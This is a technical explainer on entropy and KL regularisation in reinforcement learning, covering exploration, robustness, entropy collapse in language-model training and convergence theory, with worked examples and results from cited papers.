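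Suppose an agent must make 20 correct binary choices in a row before it receives any reward. A uniform policy succeeds about once in a million tries (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). An entropy term in the loss can at most make the policy uniform, so strengthening it doesn't solve the problem.

Directed exploration uses what the agent has already learned to decide what to try next. If a wrong choice ends the attempt, the agent can repeat the choices that worked and test an unfamiliar one at the next step. It makes at most one mistake at each of the 20 steps, so it succeeds within 21 attempts.

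Counting future entropy as reward also helps in this version of the chain, because continuing gives the agent more choices. Without discounting, and before any reward arrives, the regularised optimum makes all 21 endings equally likely, so the agent succeeds about once in 21 attempts. But if the agent keeps making choices after a mistake, there are about a million equally long routes, and the success rate is again about one in a million.

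*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) tested this harder case with a grid called DeepSea. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row per step, moving left or right each time. It reaches the reward only by moving right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty. Until the agent finds the reward, it learns from these penalties to move left. If it moves right only 45% of the time, it completes a 20-step route about once in 8.6 million tries. Soft Q-learning, which includes future entropy in its value estimates, scaled badly as the grid grew, while two methods that track uncertainty scaled well.

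O'Donoghue and colleagues explain the failure with a simpler problem. An agent has N actions. One gives a reward of 1, another gives either +2 or −2 with equal probability, and the rest give slightly less than 1. The uncertain reward is fixed, so trying that action once reveals it. Over many rounds, the test is well worth doing, even though it loses an average of 1.5 compared with taking the best action.

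The formula for the regularised optimum uses only the average reward, so it gives the uncertain action the same probability as one whose reward is always 0. With ten actions and β = 0.1, the agent tries the uncertain action about once in 200,000 rounds. Raising β makes the agent more likely to try it, but the agent then spends more time on the other inferior actions too. Even with the best β, soft Q-learning's total loss grows in proportion to the number of actions.

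Thompson sampling, one of the two successful methods, picks a possibility at random, weighted by the agent's beliefs, and acts as if it were true. So the agent has a 50% chance of trying the uncertain action in each round until it learns the answer. The other method, K-learning, keeps the exponential formula but adds a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks each time the agent tries an action. The exponential formula can therefore direct exploration if its values account for uncertainty.

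This is also a criticism of the control-as-inference view that Levine set out. In that framework, the probability that a step "was optimal" is generally not the agent's own probability that the action is best. But O'Donoghue and colleagues agree that entropy-regularised methods can do extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty. *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly treats entropy regularisation as a remedy for premature convergence. For sparse or misleading rewards, it proposes a different term that encourages the agent to move away from its earlier policies.

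### Robustness to changes

Entropy can also be useful after training, because a policy that has learned several routes to a goal may still succeed if one is blocked. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a version of this. Entropy-regularised training can maximise a lower bound on performance in the worst of a set of altered environments. The set grows with the policy's entropy, so substantial protection requires a large β.

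The guarantee for changes to how the environment behaves requires training on a more pessimistic reward than the one the designer cares about. This reward includes the log of the original reward and a term for the environment's randomness, which may be hard to estimate. The earlier *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) had a more general result for uncertain rewards. For any set of possible rewards, some reward makes entropy-regularised training produce the most robust policy, but finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

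Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the most damaging way to move the hole. Standard and entropy-regularised policies both handled small shifts, only the entropy-regularised policy handled shifts of 1.5 to 2 centimetres, and neither handled larger ones. In a navigation task, adding noise to a standard policy helped it get around a new obstacle but also sent it into penalised areas. The entropy-regularised policy had learned to act precisely near those areas and more randomly elsewhere.

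### When randomness is costly

Some tasks leave little room for random actions. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with two steps, where each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, where an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other loses 20. A positive first action leads to a bad state, where any action loses 1. The best policy is to go to the good state and then act precisely.

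At β = 1, the soft values reverse this preference. For continuous actions, the entropy of a uniform distribution is the log of its width, which is negative when the width is less than 1.

| State | Reward under the soft-optimal policy | Entropy | Sum | Value at the first step (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | log 0.2 = −1.61 | −0.61 | −0.603 |
| Bad | −1 | log 2 = 0.69 | −0.31 | −0.304 |

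The bad state has the higher soft value because the agent can act freely there. The exact optimal policy under regularisation goes there about 57% of the time. SAC did worse because its policy was a single bell curve that settled in the middle of the wrong half. More data wouldn't fix this, since the soft values are already correct. Lowering β below about 0.87 would make the good state more valuable than the bad one.

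Zhang and colleagues also proved that traps like this can be added to any problem with continuous actions. The added states can give the regularised policy any distribution of actions at a given point, while leaving the truly best policy unchanged. The proof doesn't show how often such traps occur in practice.

In their experiments, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a realistic quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on three other tasks, including one where the agent had to get around a wall. PPO, running without an entropy bonus, got stuck in front of the wall, although one large sideways move would have avoided it. Random actions can find a detour that short, but not the way through a 20-step chain.

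SAC and PPO differ in many ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that entropy caused the failures. A more direct test added a second critic that ignored entropy. When the two critics' estimates differed greatly, the policy followed the one without entropy, which mostly corrected SAC's behaviour in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. Adjusting β automatically helped in some of the difficult tasks but never beat PPO in them. Automatic adjustment uses the same β for every state, but these tasks need precision mainly at critical moments.

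### Lowering entropy on purpose

Some researchers have instead trained language models to be less random. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used low entropy as the only reward, with no information about which answers were right. Scores rose on mathematics and science questions across several model families. The models that gained the most had started near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, so part of the improvement may have come from better-formatted answers. Models that already followed instructions also improved.

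*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) matched or exceeded the results of reinforcement learning with large labelled datasets, using only a single unlabelled question and a few training steps. According to the paper, this works because training makes the model more confident in correct reasoning it could already produce, without adding new knowledge.

That explanation also implies that entropy minimisation helps only when the model's most likely answer is usually right, because it makes that answer even more likely. In the three-answer example, the untrained model gives the wrong answer, A, 60% of the time, so lowering entropy makes A more common and accuracy falls from 40% towards zero. If B had started at 60% and A at 30%, the same training would have raised accuracy from 70% towards 100%. A program that checks answers can correct the first model, because it rewards B and C even while A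 is more common.

Lower entropy can also make repeated sampling less useful, as happened in Yu and colleagues' GTPO runs. Deliberately minimising entropy could well have the same effect, since it also concentrates probability on the answers a model is already most likely to give.

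## How is entropy kept up when training language models?

The simplest remedy for entropy collapse is a plain entropy bonus, but it often has little effect in language-model training. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) added one to GRPO and raised a small mathematics model's average score on six benchmarks from 45.0% to 45.2%. Newer methods restrict the bonus to some tokens, vary its strength or change the update itself.

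### Why a plain bonus works badly

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and few of them make sense at any given point. A plain entropy bonus pulls the policy towards all tokens equally. Suppose the right token earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. With three tokens and β = 0.1, the regularised optimum picks a wrong one about once in 11,000 tries. With 100,000 tokens and the same β, it picks a wrong one 82% of the time, because the very small probabilities of the wrong tokens add up.

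Shen proved a bound that shows the same problem for whole responses. If training with a bonus has almost converged, so that the gradient is no larger than ε, then

```
reward lost  ≤  ε² / (2βC)  +  β · log( nᵀ / K )
```

Here n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, T is the length of a response, K is the number of best responses, and C is a factor that depends on the policy. Without a bonus, the bound is proportional to ε instead of ε². So the bonus can help optimisation, but it adds the second term, which grows with the length of the response and the rarity of good ones. For 1,000-token responses, a vocabulary of 100,000, one best response and β = 0.002, that term is about 23. The whole reward is at most 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. (It is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the bonus does harm.)

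Two experiments fit this account. In an artificial problem with 100,000 actions, Shen's plain bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when optimal actions were much rarer. *TRE* (2026) varied the maximum response length and found that a mild bonus improved PPO on short outputs but harmed it as outputs grew longer.

Choosing a better coefficient only partly solves the problem. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a coefficient that is too small fails to prevent collapse, and one that is too large adds excessive randomness. The right value can also change during a run. In one of Shen's runs with a fixed coefficient, entropy held steady at first, then fluctuated sharply after about 200 steps while accuracy levelled off.

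### A bonus on fewer tokens

Shen's alternative, AEnt, leaves the least likely tokens at each position out of the entropy bonus. It rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one and calculates the bonus from those. A pretrained model has usually learned which tokens are implausible, so there is little to gain from encouraging them.

AEnt also adjusts the coefficient. In the first of two experiments, it kept the coefficient between 0.0006 and 0.009, raising it when the restricted entropy fell below 0.15 and lowering it when the entropy exceeded 0.24. Shen used 7,500 mathematics problems to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 40,000 to train a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average accuracy over the six benchmarks.

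| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| GRPO with a plain bonus | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| AEnt | 46.8% | 64.4% |

Shen chose each method's best checkpoint by its test scores, which makes differences of one or two points less certain. In a separate comparison, AEnt was about as accurate with a fixed coefficient as with an adaptive one, but with the fixed coefficient entropy rose sharply and the responses became longer and more repetitive. The accuracy gain therefore seems to come from the restriction, while the adaptive coefficient keeps training stable.

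The theory doesn't fully explain why the restriction helps. AEnt discarded only a quarter to a third of the vocabulary. Removing a third of 100,000 tokens lowers the log of the vocabulary size from 11.5 to 11.1, so the troublesome term in the bound hardly changes. Shen doesn't analyse the restricted bonus theoretically.

Other methods select positions in the text instead of tokens in the vocabulary. Most positions in a reasoning trace leave little choice of next token, but a few determine how the reasoning continues. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a method that raises the advantage at high-entropy positions and leaves it unchanged elsewhere.

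### Holding entropy at a target

An adaptive coefficient needs a target entropy. In one set-up, Jin and colleagues set the floor at about 0.37, the untrained model's entropy on 1,000 training prompts.

*EntroPIC* (2025) instead reweights right and wrong samples, using the opposite effects that positive and negative advantages have on entropy. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) also derives these effects. EntroPIC sets the weights with a proportional–integral controller. The proportional part responds to the current gap between entropy and its target, and the integral part responds to the gaps accumulated so far. When training reused older samples, the proportional part alone could not hold entropy steady, but the two together could. This makes sense if training constantly pushes entropy down, because a proportional correction vanishes when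 the gap does and so can't supply the constant upward push needed to stay at the target.

A single target may also suit some tasks better than others. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore measures entropy separately for each prompt's group of answers. It weakens positive advantages in low-entropy groups and negative advantages in high-entropy groups. The paper reports better results than GRPO and other entropy-control methods across thirteen benchmarks, from mathematics to instruction-following.

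Agents that act over many turns pose another problem, because an early random choice affects everything that follows. Entropy-regularised policy optimisation (EPO), a 2025 method for such agents, averages entropy over the turns of an episode. It adds a penalty when entropy leaves a band around its average from earlier training, which limits both sudden rises and sudden falls.

### Asymmetric clipping

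DAPO, which ByteDance released in 2025, preserves entropy without an entropy bonus. It raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% and keeps the lower one at 20%.

The upper limit matters only for tokens whose probability has room to rise. A token with probability 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so the limit never affects it, whereas a token with probability 0.01 reaches the standard limit at 0.012. If a useful token's probability rises as far as the limit allows in every batch, it takes 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 under the standard limit and 16 under DAPO's. DAPO leaves the lower limit unchanged, so unpromising rare tokens don't disappear any faster.

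Petrenko and colleagues proved that if every token's ratio stays within the limits, one round of updates can lower entropy by at most 20% and raise it by at most 28%. But these bounds don't determine whether entropy rises or falls, and in some of their runs DAPO's entropy grew out of control. Their variant, ADAPO, adjusts the upper limit between 20% and 32%, multiplying it by 1.05 when entropy is below its starting value and by 0.95 when entropy is above it.

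### Limits on high-covariance tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, target the tokens that contribute most to the covariance between log probability and advantage. A token's contribution is the product of its log probability and its advantage, after subtracting the batch average from each. Clip-Cov removes a small number of high-covariance tokens from the update, while KL-Cov keeps them but applies a KL penalty to them. According to *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), KL-Cov penalises 0.02% of tokens by default.

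We can work out which tokens these are likely to be. If average entropy is 0.37, as in Jin and colleagues' model, the average log probability of sampled tokens is −0.37. A near-certain token is 0.37 above that average, the maximum possible, while a token with probability 0.001 is 6.5 below it. If the average advantage is zero, a near-certain token in a right answer with advantage +1 contributes 0.37, while the rare token in a wrong answer with advantage −1 contributes 6.5. So both methods should mainly keep unlikely tokens in wrong answers from becoming even less likely.

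This is consistent with measurements from Yu and colleagues' GRPO runs, where the top 1% of tokens accounted for 83% to 92% of the positive covariance in failed answers, but only about 10% in successful ones.

Yu and colleagues also compared the two methods with GRPO on Qwen2.5 models, averaging accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. With three billion parameters, Clip-Cov scored 27.8%, GRPO 24.4% and KL-Cov 23.4%. With seven billion, KL-Cov scored 35.7% and GRPO 31.7%. These gaps are weaker evidence than they appear, because three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems and each result comes from a single run. On those three benchmarks, the seven-billion-parameter KL-Cov model solved nine more problems than GRPO, but it did worse on the other two.

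Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the larger Clip-Cov run's accuracy on a standard problem set fell from 60.8% to 0.2%, and its answers ran on until they hit the length limit. Once nearly every answer was wrong, most groups had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely had any tokens to act on.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies a KL penalty only where the model is already confident, and makes the penalty strongest for high-covariance tokens.

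Lei and Baehr (2026), in *A Comparative Theoretical Analysis Of Entropy Control Methods In Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that a plain bonus affects every token and permanently shifts the optimum, whereas a covariance-based penalty affects few tokens and loses its bias if its coefficient gradually falls to zero. But a plain bonus also loses its bias when its coefficient falls to zero, so the remaining advantage of the covariance methods is that they disturb fewer tokens during training.

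### Changing the advantage

Petrenko and colleagues' other method, REPO, subtracts a multiple of the centred log probability L from each token's advantage:

```
new advantage(a) = adv(a) − β · L(a)
```

In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, the correct answers B and C both start with an advantage of 0.6. REPO raises this to 0.63 for B and 0.74 for C, so it reinforces C, the rarer answer, more strongly each time it appears, although B still gains more overall.

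On average, this has exactly the same effect on the policy as an entropy bonus, but REPO needs only the probability of the token the model chose at each position. To compute an exact bonus, you need the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position.

REPO-R, the version tested, scales the correction by the size of the advantage. At its strongest setting, a token with probability 0.01 gets about 23% more credit in a right answer and 23% less blame in a wrong one. A controller doubles the correction when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above that level. If entropy stays too high, the controller can reverse the correction's sign.

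Petrenko and colleagues tested these methods on AppWorld, the tool-use benchmark. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on 90 tasks and tested them on 168 normal and 417 harder tasks. LOOP, GRPO, DAPO and ADAPO go through each batch twice. RLOO calculates advantages the same way as LOOP but makes only one update per batch, with no clipping. GSPO clips whole answers instead of single tokens. Each score is an average over three runs.

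| Algorithm | 8B: normal / harder | 8B: entropy change | 32B: normal / harder | 32B: entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% / 21% | −64% | 67% / 46% | −57% |
| GRPO with adaptive bonus | 48% / 26% | −6% | 71% / 49% | +27% |
| GRPO with REPO-R | 49% / 25% | −9% | 73% / 54% | +7% |
| LOOP | 40% / 19% | −53% | 66% / 45% | −60% |
| DAPO | 51% / 28% | +40% | 73% / 52% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 53% / 30% | −2% | 78% / 58% | +102% |
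| GSPO | 56% / 32% | +2% | 69% / 51% | −14% |
| RLOO | 53% / 32% | +4% | 77% / 61% | −36% |

REPO-R did about as well as the adaptive bonus on the smaller model and somewhat better on the larger one, though its scores there varied by four to six points between runs. This is roughly as expected, given their equivalence. The memory saving is clearer, since the plain bonus needed GPUs with more memory to train the 32B model.

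RLOO has no entropy term, yet it got the highest average on the harder tasks with the 32B model and tied for the highest with the 8B model. Its best 32B run scored 79% on the normal tasks and 71% on the harder ones, a record for the benchmark when the paper was submitted. It also beat LOOP by 11 to 16 points, a bigger improvement than any entropy control made over the algorithm it modified. But using each batch only once means that sampling and training have to take turns, which leaves hardware idle.

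### Does higher entropy cause better results?

An experiment testing whether preventing entropy collapse helps should change entropy and as little else as possible. Adding the adaptive bonus to GRPO comes close to this, and it prevented most of the entropy loss on AppWorld and raised scores by two to five points. Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus improved accuracy by a similar amount on the 2024 AIME. Preventing collapse therefore seems to help modestly.

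Changing only the clipping limits, from LOOP's to DAPO's, raised AppWorld scores by 7 to 11 points. This is less direct evidence about entropy, because a wider upper limit also lets the model learn rare but useful actions faster, which could improve the score whatever happened to overall entropy.

Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy over the whole run matters more than entropy at the end. For each checkpoint, they summed the run's entropy up to that point and found that the total correlated with test accuracy, more strongly on AppWorld than on AIME. But this total can only grow during training, and accuracy usually rises too, so some correlation would appear among checkpoints even if entropy had no effect.

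Their AIME results for Qwen3-32B show the opposite pattern. The table lists the algorithms by how much entropy had changed at the best checkpoint.

| Algorithm | Entropy change | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +28% | 53% | 39% |
| GRPO | +40% | 51% | 36% |
| REPO-R | +117% | 49% | 35% |
| ADAPO | +198% | 46% | 34% |
| DAPO | +519% | 43% | 31% |

The more entropy rose, the lower the accuracy. One possible reason is the 4,096-token limit on responses in these runs. If high entropy made answers longer, as in Shen's run with a fixed coefficient, the limit would have cut more of them off. The table also shows only a correlation, and there was no entropy collapse under GRPO to prevent.

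The starting model also affects whether entropy collapses. On AppWorld with the older Qwen2.5-32B, RLOO's entropy collapsed while LOOP's did not, the reverse of the pattern with Qwen3. The final scores of all the algorithms tested on Qwen2.5-32B were within about four points of one another.

Yu and colleagues likewise found no stable relationship between entropy and accuracy across six algorithms. With the three-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy and one of the lowest final entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but was less accurate.

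These results have led some researchers to control where entropy remains instead of how much there is. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) uses separate settings for right and wrong answers, to preserve entropy in successful reasoning and remove it from failed attempts. *Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* proposes that raising entropy helps when the model's uncertainty differs widely between successes and failures, and that lowering it helps when the difference is small. A method that switches between the two during training improved pass@k by 6.7% on the 2024 AIME and 17.5% on puzzles, compared with reinforcement learning without entropy control.

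## Do these penalties make training converge faster?

Entropy and KL penalties often make training converge faster, but towards a different policy. Several theorems show that regularised training needs fewer updates or samples than training on reward alone. Most of them measure progress towards the regularised optimum, which usually earns less reward than the best policy. Making the penalty coefficient β small enough to close that gap also removes much of the speedup.

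The number of updates and the number of samples are separate measures of how fast training converges. If a program knows the rules of its environment, it can calculate exact gradients, so only the number of updates matters. A program that learns from experience also needs enough samples to find out which actions are good.

### Updates with exact gradients

In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that policy gradient without regularisation has an error of order 1/t after t updates, for softmax policies with exact gradients. The error is the gap between the best possible reward and the policy's average reward.

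The proof relies on a gradient-dominance inequality, which sets a minimum slope for any policy that isn't yet optimal. For a problem with one situation and one best action a*, it is

```
‖∇θ E[r]‖  ≥  π(a*) · gap,   where gap = r(a*) − E[r]
```

With a step size of 0.4 and rewards between 0 and 1, each update raises the average reward by at least a fifth of the squared length of the gradient. The guaranteed improvement is therefore proportional to the square of the gap. Halving the gap cuts the guaranteed improvement to a quarter, so each further halving takes twice as many updates as the last, which gives the 1/t rate.

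Mei and colleagues also proved that the rate can't be better than 1/t. If Δ is the difference in reward between the best action and the second best, the error eventually stays above Δ²/(6t) for any step size up to 1.

The factor π(a*) can matter more than the rate. If the policy rarely chooses the best action, the gradient can be tiny even when the policy is far from optimal. Mei and colleagues showed this with three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From the starting policy (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), training came close to the optimum within 100 updates. From (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it took more than 7,000 updates to escape the second-best action.

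In the slow run, the average reward starts at 0.149, so the first two actions have large advantages, 0.851 and 0.751. But the policy chooses the second action five times as often as the first, so the second action's logit rises 4.4 times as fast. Once the second action has almost all the probability, the average reward is close to 0.9, and the first action, which is the best one, has an advantage of only about 0.1. When its probability is 0.004, for example, its logit rises by just 0.00016 per update. Training plateaus even though the gradients are exact and there is nothing left to discover.

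An entropy bonus strengthens the push towards rare actions. At the same point on the plateau, a bonus with β = 0.1 raises the best action's advantage from about 0.1 to 0.65. The inequality also changes. If J is reward plus entropy bonus, and the gap is now the distance from the highest possible J, then

```
‖∇θ J‖  ≥  C · √gap
```

Each update is now guaranteed to remove at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error. The error therefore falls exponentially, although optimisation researchers call this linear convergence.

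The fraction can be very small, because C depends on √β and on the smallest probability of any action. In the example with β = 1, the regularised optimum is about (0.43, 0.39, 0.18). Near it, an update with step size 0.4 brings the logits at least 7% closer to their optimal values. With β = 0.1, the optimum is about (0.73, 0.27, 0.0001), and the guaranteed improvement is less than 0.001%. What converges slowly is mostly the exact probability of the worst action, which hardly affects the reward. The stronger bonus guarantees much faster convergence, but its optimum has an average reward of 0.80, compared with 0.97 for the weaker one.

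### Natural policy gradient and mirror descent

There is another way off the plateau. Ordinary policy gradient limits how far the parameters move, whereas natural policy gradient limits how much the policy itself changes, measured by KL divergence. For a softmax policy with one situation, this cancels the factor π(a) in the update. A rare action's logit then rises by the step size η times its advantage, however rare the action is, and the new policy is

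```
π_new(a)  ∝  π_old(a) · exp( η · r(a) )
```

This is the penalty towards the previous policy described earlier, with β = 1/η. Another name for the method is mirror descent.

From the bad starting policy with η = 0.4, each update multiplies the odds of the best action against the second best by e^0.04. The odds go from 1:5 to 10:1 in about 98 updates without an entropy bonus, and the plateau has disappeared. The step sizes aren't equivalent, though, because an update of size 0.4 changes the policy much more here than in ordinary policy gradient.

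Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, analysed the combination of natural policy gradient and an entropy bonus. For one situation, the update becomes

```
π_new(a)  ∝  π_old(a)^(1 − ηβ) · exp( η · r(a) )
```

Each update multiplies the distance from the regularised optimum, measured in log probabilities, by 1 − ηβ. With η = 1/β, the old policy drops out of the formula and a single update reaches the optimum. For problems with many steps, Cen and colleagues proved that reaching an error of ε takes about (1/ηβ)·log(1/ε) updates, almost regardless of the number of states. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Cen and colleagues, 2021) cites a result by Li and colleagues that ordinary softmax policy gradient without regularisation can take a number of updates exponential in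 the number of states. The paper also extends linear convergence to other regularisers, including some that enforce safety constraints.

When Cen and colleagues wrote, the best guarantee for unregularised natural policy gradient with a fixed step size required on the order of 1/ε updates, so the entropy bonus seemed to speed up convergence greatly. Later work narrowed the difference. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the unregularised method also converges exponentially, at a rate set by the gap Δ between the best and second-best actions. The table compares the four methods for a problem with a single state, omitting constants and slower-changing factors.

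| Method | Error after t updates | Converges to |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 1/t | the best policy |
| Policy gradient with entropy bonus | exp(−ct), where c may be tiny | the regularised optimum |
| Natural policy gradient | exp(−Δηt) | the best policy |
| Natural policy gradient with entropy bonus | (1 − ηβ)^t | the regularised optimum |

In the three-action example Δ is 0.1, so with β = 0.1 and η = 0.4 both natural methods shrink their error by about 4% per update. The unregularised method approaches a policy that always chooses the best action, while the regularised method approaches one that chooses it 73% of the time. The entropy bonus helps more when Δ is very small, because the regularised method's convergence rate doesn't depend on Δ. But when two actions are almost equally good, choosing the worse one loses little reward.

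Müller and Cayci also found an exact link between the two kinds of KL penalty. After running in infinitely small steps for a time t, unregularised natural policy gradient reaches the optimum for a KL penalty of strength 1/t towards the starting policy. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as adding that penalty. If several policies are equally good, natural policy gradient converges to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. In the earlier example, where answers B and C are equally good, it would keep their original ratio of three to one, whereas ordinary policy gradient does not.

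### Fewer samples

When rewards are uncertain, regularisation reduces the loss from mistakes, provided that loss is measured against the regularised optimum. Suppose one answer is truly better than another by 0.01, but looks worse by 0.01 in the available data. A policy that always picks the apparent winner loses 0.01. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the regularised policy gives the worse answer 52.5% of the time instead of 47.5%, and falls short of the regularised optimum by 0.0005. If both gaps were half as large, the first loss would halve and the second would fall to a quarter.

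In general, an estimation error of δ causes a loss of about δ without regularisation and about δ²/β with it, once δ is small compared with β. Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√n after n samples, so the loss shrinks like 1/√n without regularisation and like 1/(βn) with it.

Regret is the total loss over T rounds of learning. It grows like √T in the first case and like (log T)/β in the second. Going from ten thousand rounds to a million multiplies √T by ten but increases log T by only 50%.

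Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for learners that choose their own data. Their bound for problems with one decision per round is of order

```
(d/β) · log( N · T )
```

where N is the number of reward functions the learner considers possible, and d measures how often new data can surprise it. They proved a similar bound for problems with many steps. An earlier result with comparably fast learning required the reference policy to cover the possible answers well, and theirs does not. However, their algorithm gives actions the benefit of the doubt when their rewards are uncertain. It therefore includes directed exploration, and the bound doesn't show that a KL penalty explores well without it.

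This advantage disappears when regularisation is weak. For K actions, T rounds and regularisation strength β, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on regret of about (K/β)·log²T and shows that no algorithm can do better than order (K/β)·log T in the worst case. If β is small enough, regret is instead of order √(KT), whatever the exact value of β. With ten actions and a million rounds, (K/β)·log T and √(KT) are equal at β ≈ 0.04, ignoring constants.

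For problems with many steps, Liu found in November 2026 how many samples a learner needs, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

```
samples  ≈  K · H³ / ( ε · max(ε, β) )
```

K is the number of state–action pairs. H (not the entropy here) is the effective number of steps, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount γ. ε is the allowed shortfall from the regularised optimum, and rewards are between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner knows the rewards and can try any action in any state, but has to learn where each action leads. The formula holds when ε is at most about the smaller of H and H²/β.

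If ε is larger than β, the formula gives K·H³/ε², the same as without regularisation. If ε is smaller than β, regularisation reduces the number of samples by a factor of β/ε. For example, 25 states with four actions each give K = 100. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives ten million samples without regularisation and one million with β = 1, ignoring constants.

Earlier guarantees for the fast regime grew as H⁵, so Liu's result also shows that regularisation need not make long tasks harder to learn. In simulations with H = 40, the error stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted pattern as the number of samples per pair grew from 100 to 30 million.

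The limit on ε is necessary because a strong enough penalty makes the problem trivial. Liu showed that the reference policy falls short of the regularised optimum by at most H³/(8β). With H = 10 and β = 1,250, that is 0.1, so the learner meets the target without collecting any data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) warns of the same problem in learning from a fixed dataset. A stronger penalty can improve the guarantee, but it also changes the objective, and eventually the reference policy is accurate enough on its own.

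### The cost of aiming at a different policy

With a uniform reference, the regularised optimum's reward can be up to β·H·log|A| below that of the best policy, where |A| is the number of actions. In the example with H = 10, four actions and β = 1, this bound is 13.9, but total reward cannot exceed 10. The million samples therefore produce a policy close to the regularised optimum, with no useful guarantee about its reward.

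To keep this bias below 0.1, β must be at most 0.1/(10 × log 4), or about 0.007. This is far below ε, so max(ε, β) equals ε and the sample requirement returns to K·H³/ε², which removes the advantage. The bias alone may also use up the whole allowed error. Liu reaches the same conclusion for regularisation used only to find the unregularised optimum.

The number of updates can rise in the same way. To find a policy within ε of the true optimum, Cen and colleagues set β to ε/(4H·log|A|), about 0.002 in this example. With a fixed step size, the number of updates is again of order 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Raising the step size to (1 − γ)/β as β falls reduces the number of updates to about H·log(1/ε). But that step makes each action's new probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated long-run value. With β = 0.007, overestimating one action's value by 0.05 multiplies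 its odds by more than a thousand.

The bias is often smaller than the worst case. Müller and Cayci proved that it eventually shrinks like exp(−Δ/β) as β falls, far faster than the bound proportional to β. With the three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, β = 0.02 gives a bound of 0.022, but the actual loss is 0.0007. A moderate β can therefore be nearly harmless when the best action is clearly better than the rest. Such problems may also need fewer samples, with or without regularisation, so a comparison with the worst-case bound for unregularised learning may overstate the penalty's benefit.

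A good reference policy also reduces the bias. For a single choice, Müller and Cayci's general bound on the bias is β times the smallest KL divergence of any optimal policy from the reference. If a language model gives right answers 90% of the time, that divergence is log(1/0.9), or 0.105, and with β = 0.1 the bias is at most about 0.01. If it gives a right answer once in a million tries, the divergence is 13.8 and the bound rises to 1.4, more than the reward for a right answer.

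Sometimes the bias is intended. A developer may want a model to stay close to its starting point, for example to preserve existing abilities. The regularised optimum is then the actual target, and the penalty does reduce the number of samples needed to reach it.

### Lowering β during training

One compromise is to start with strong regularisation and weaken it later, as Ahmed and colleagues did in their grid experiment, but it is hard to prove that a particular schedule converges quickly.

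Mei and colleagues analysed two schedules for problems with one situation. The first keeps β fixed until the best action is the most likely, then switches the bonus off. Ordinary policy gradient can then finish without hitting a plateau, and its error no longer depends on a lucky starting policy. But the bound on the length of the first stage grows like e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Choosing when to switch also requires knowing Δ, though Mei and colleagues suggest switching when the policy stops changing.

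Mei and colleagues' second schedule lowers β gradually, in proportion to Δ/log t. The bias then disappears faster than 1/t if the constant of proportionality is below 1. The proof is incomplete because linear convergence relied on every action keeping some minimum probability, and that minimum goes to zero as the policy approaches the best one. They conjectured that the schedule converges faster than 1/t in some cases and saw this in simulations, but left the general question open.

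For natural policy gradient, Müller and Cayci choose a single β according to the planned number of updates, t. The optimisation error shrinks roughly like exp(−ηβt) and the bias like exp(−Δ/β). Setting the two exponents equal gives

```
β = √( Δ / (ηt) ),   total error ≈ exp( −√(Δηt) )
```

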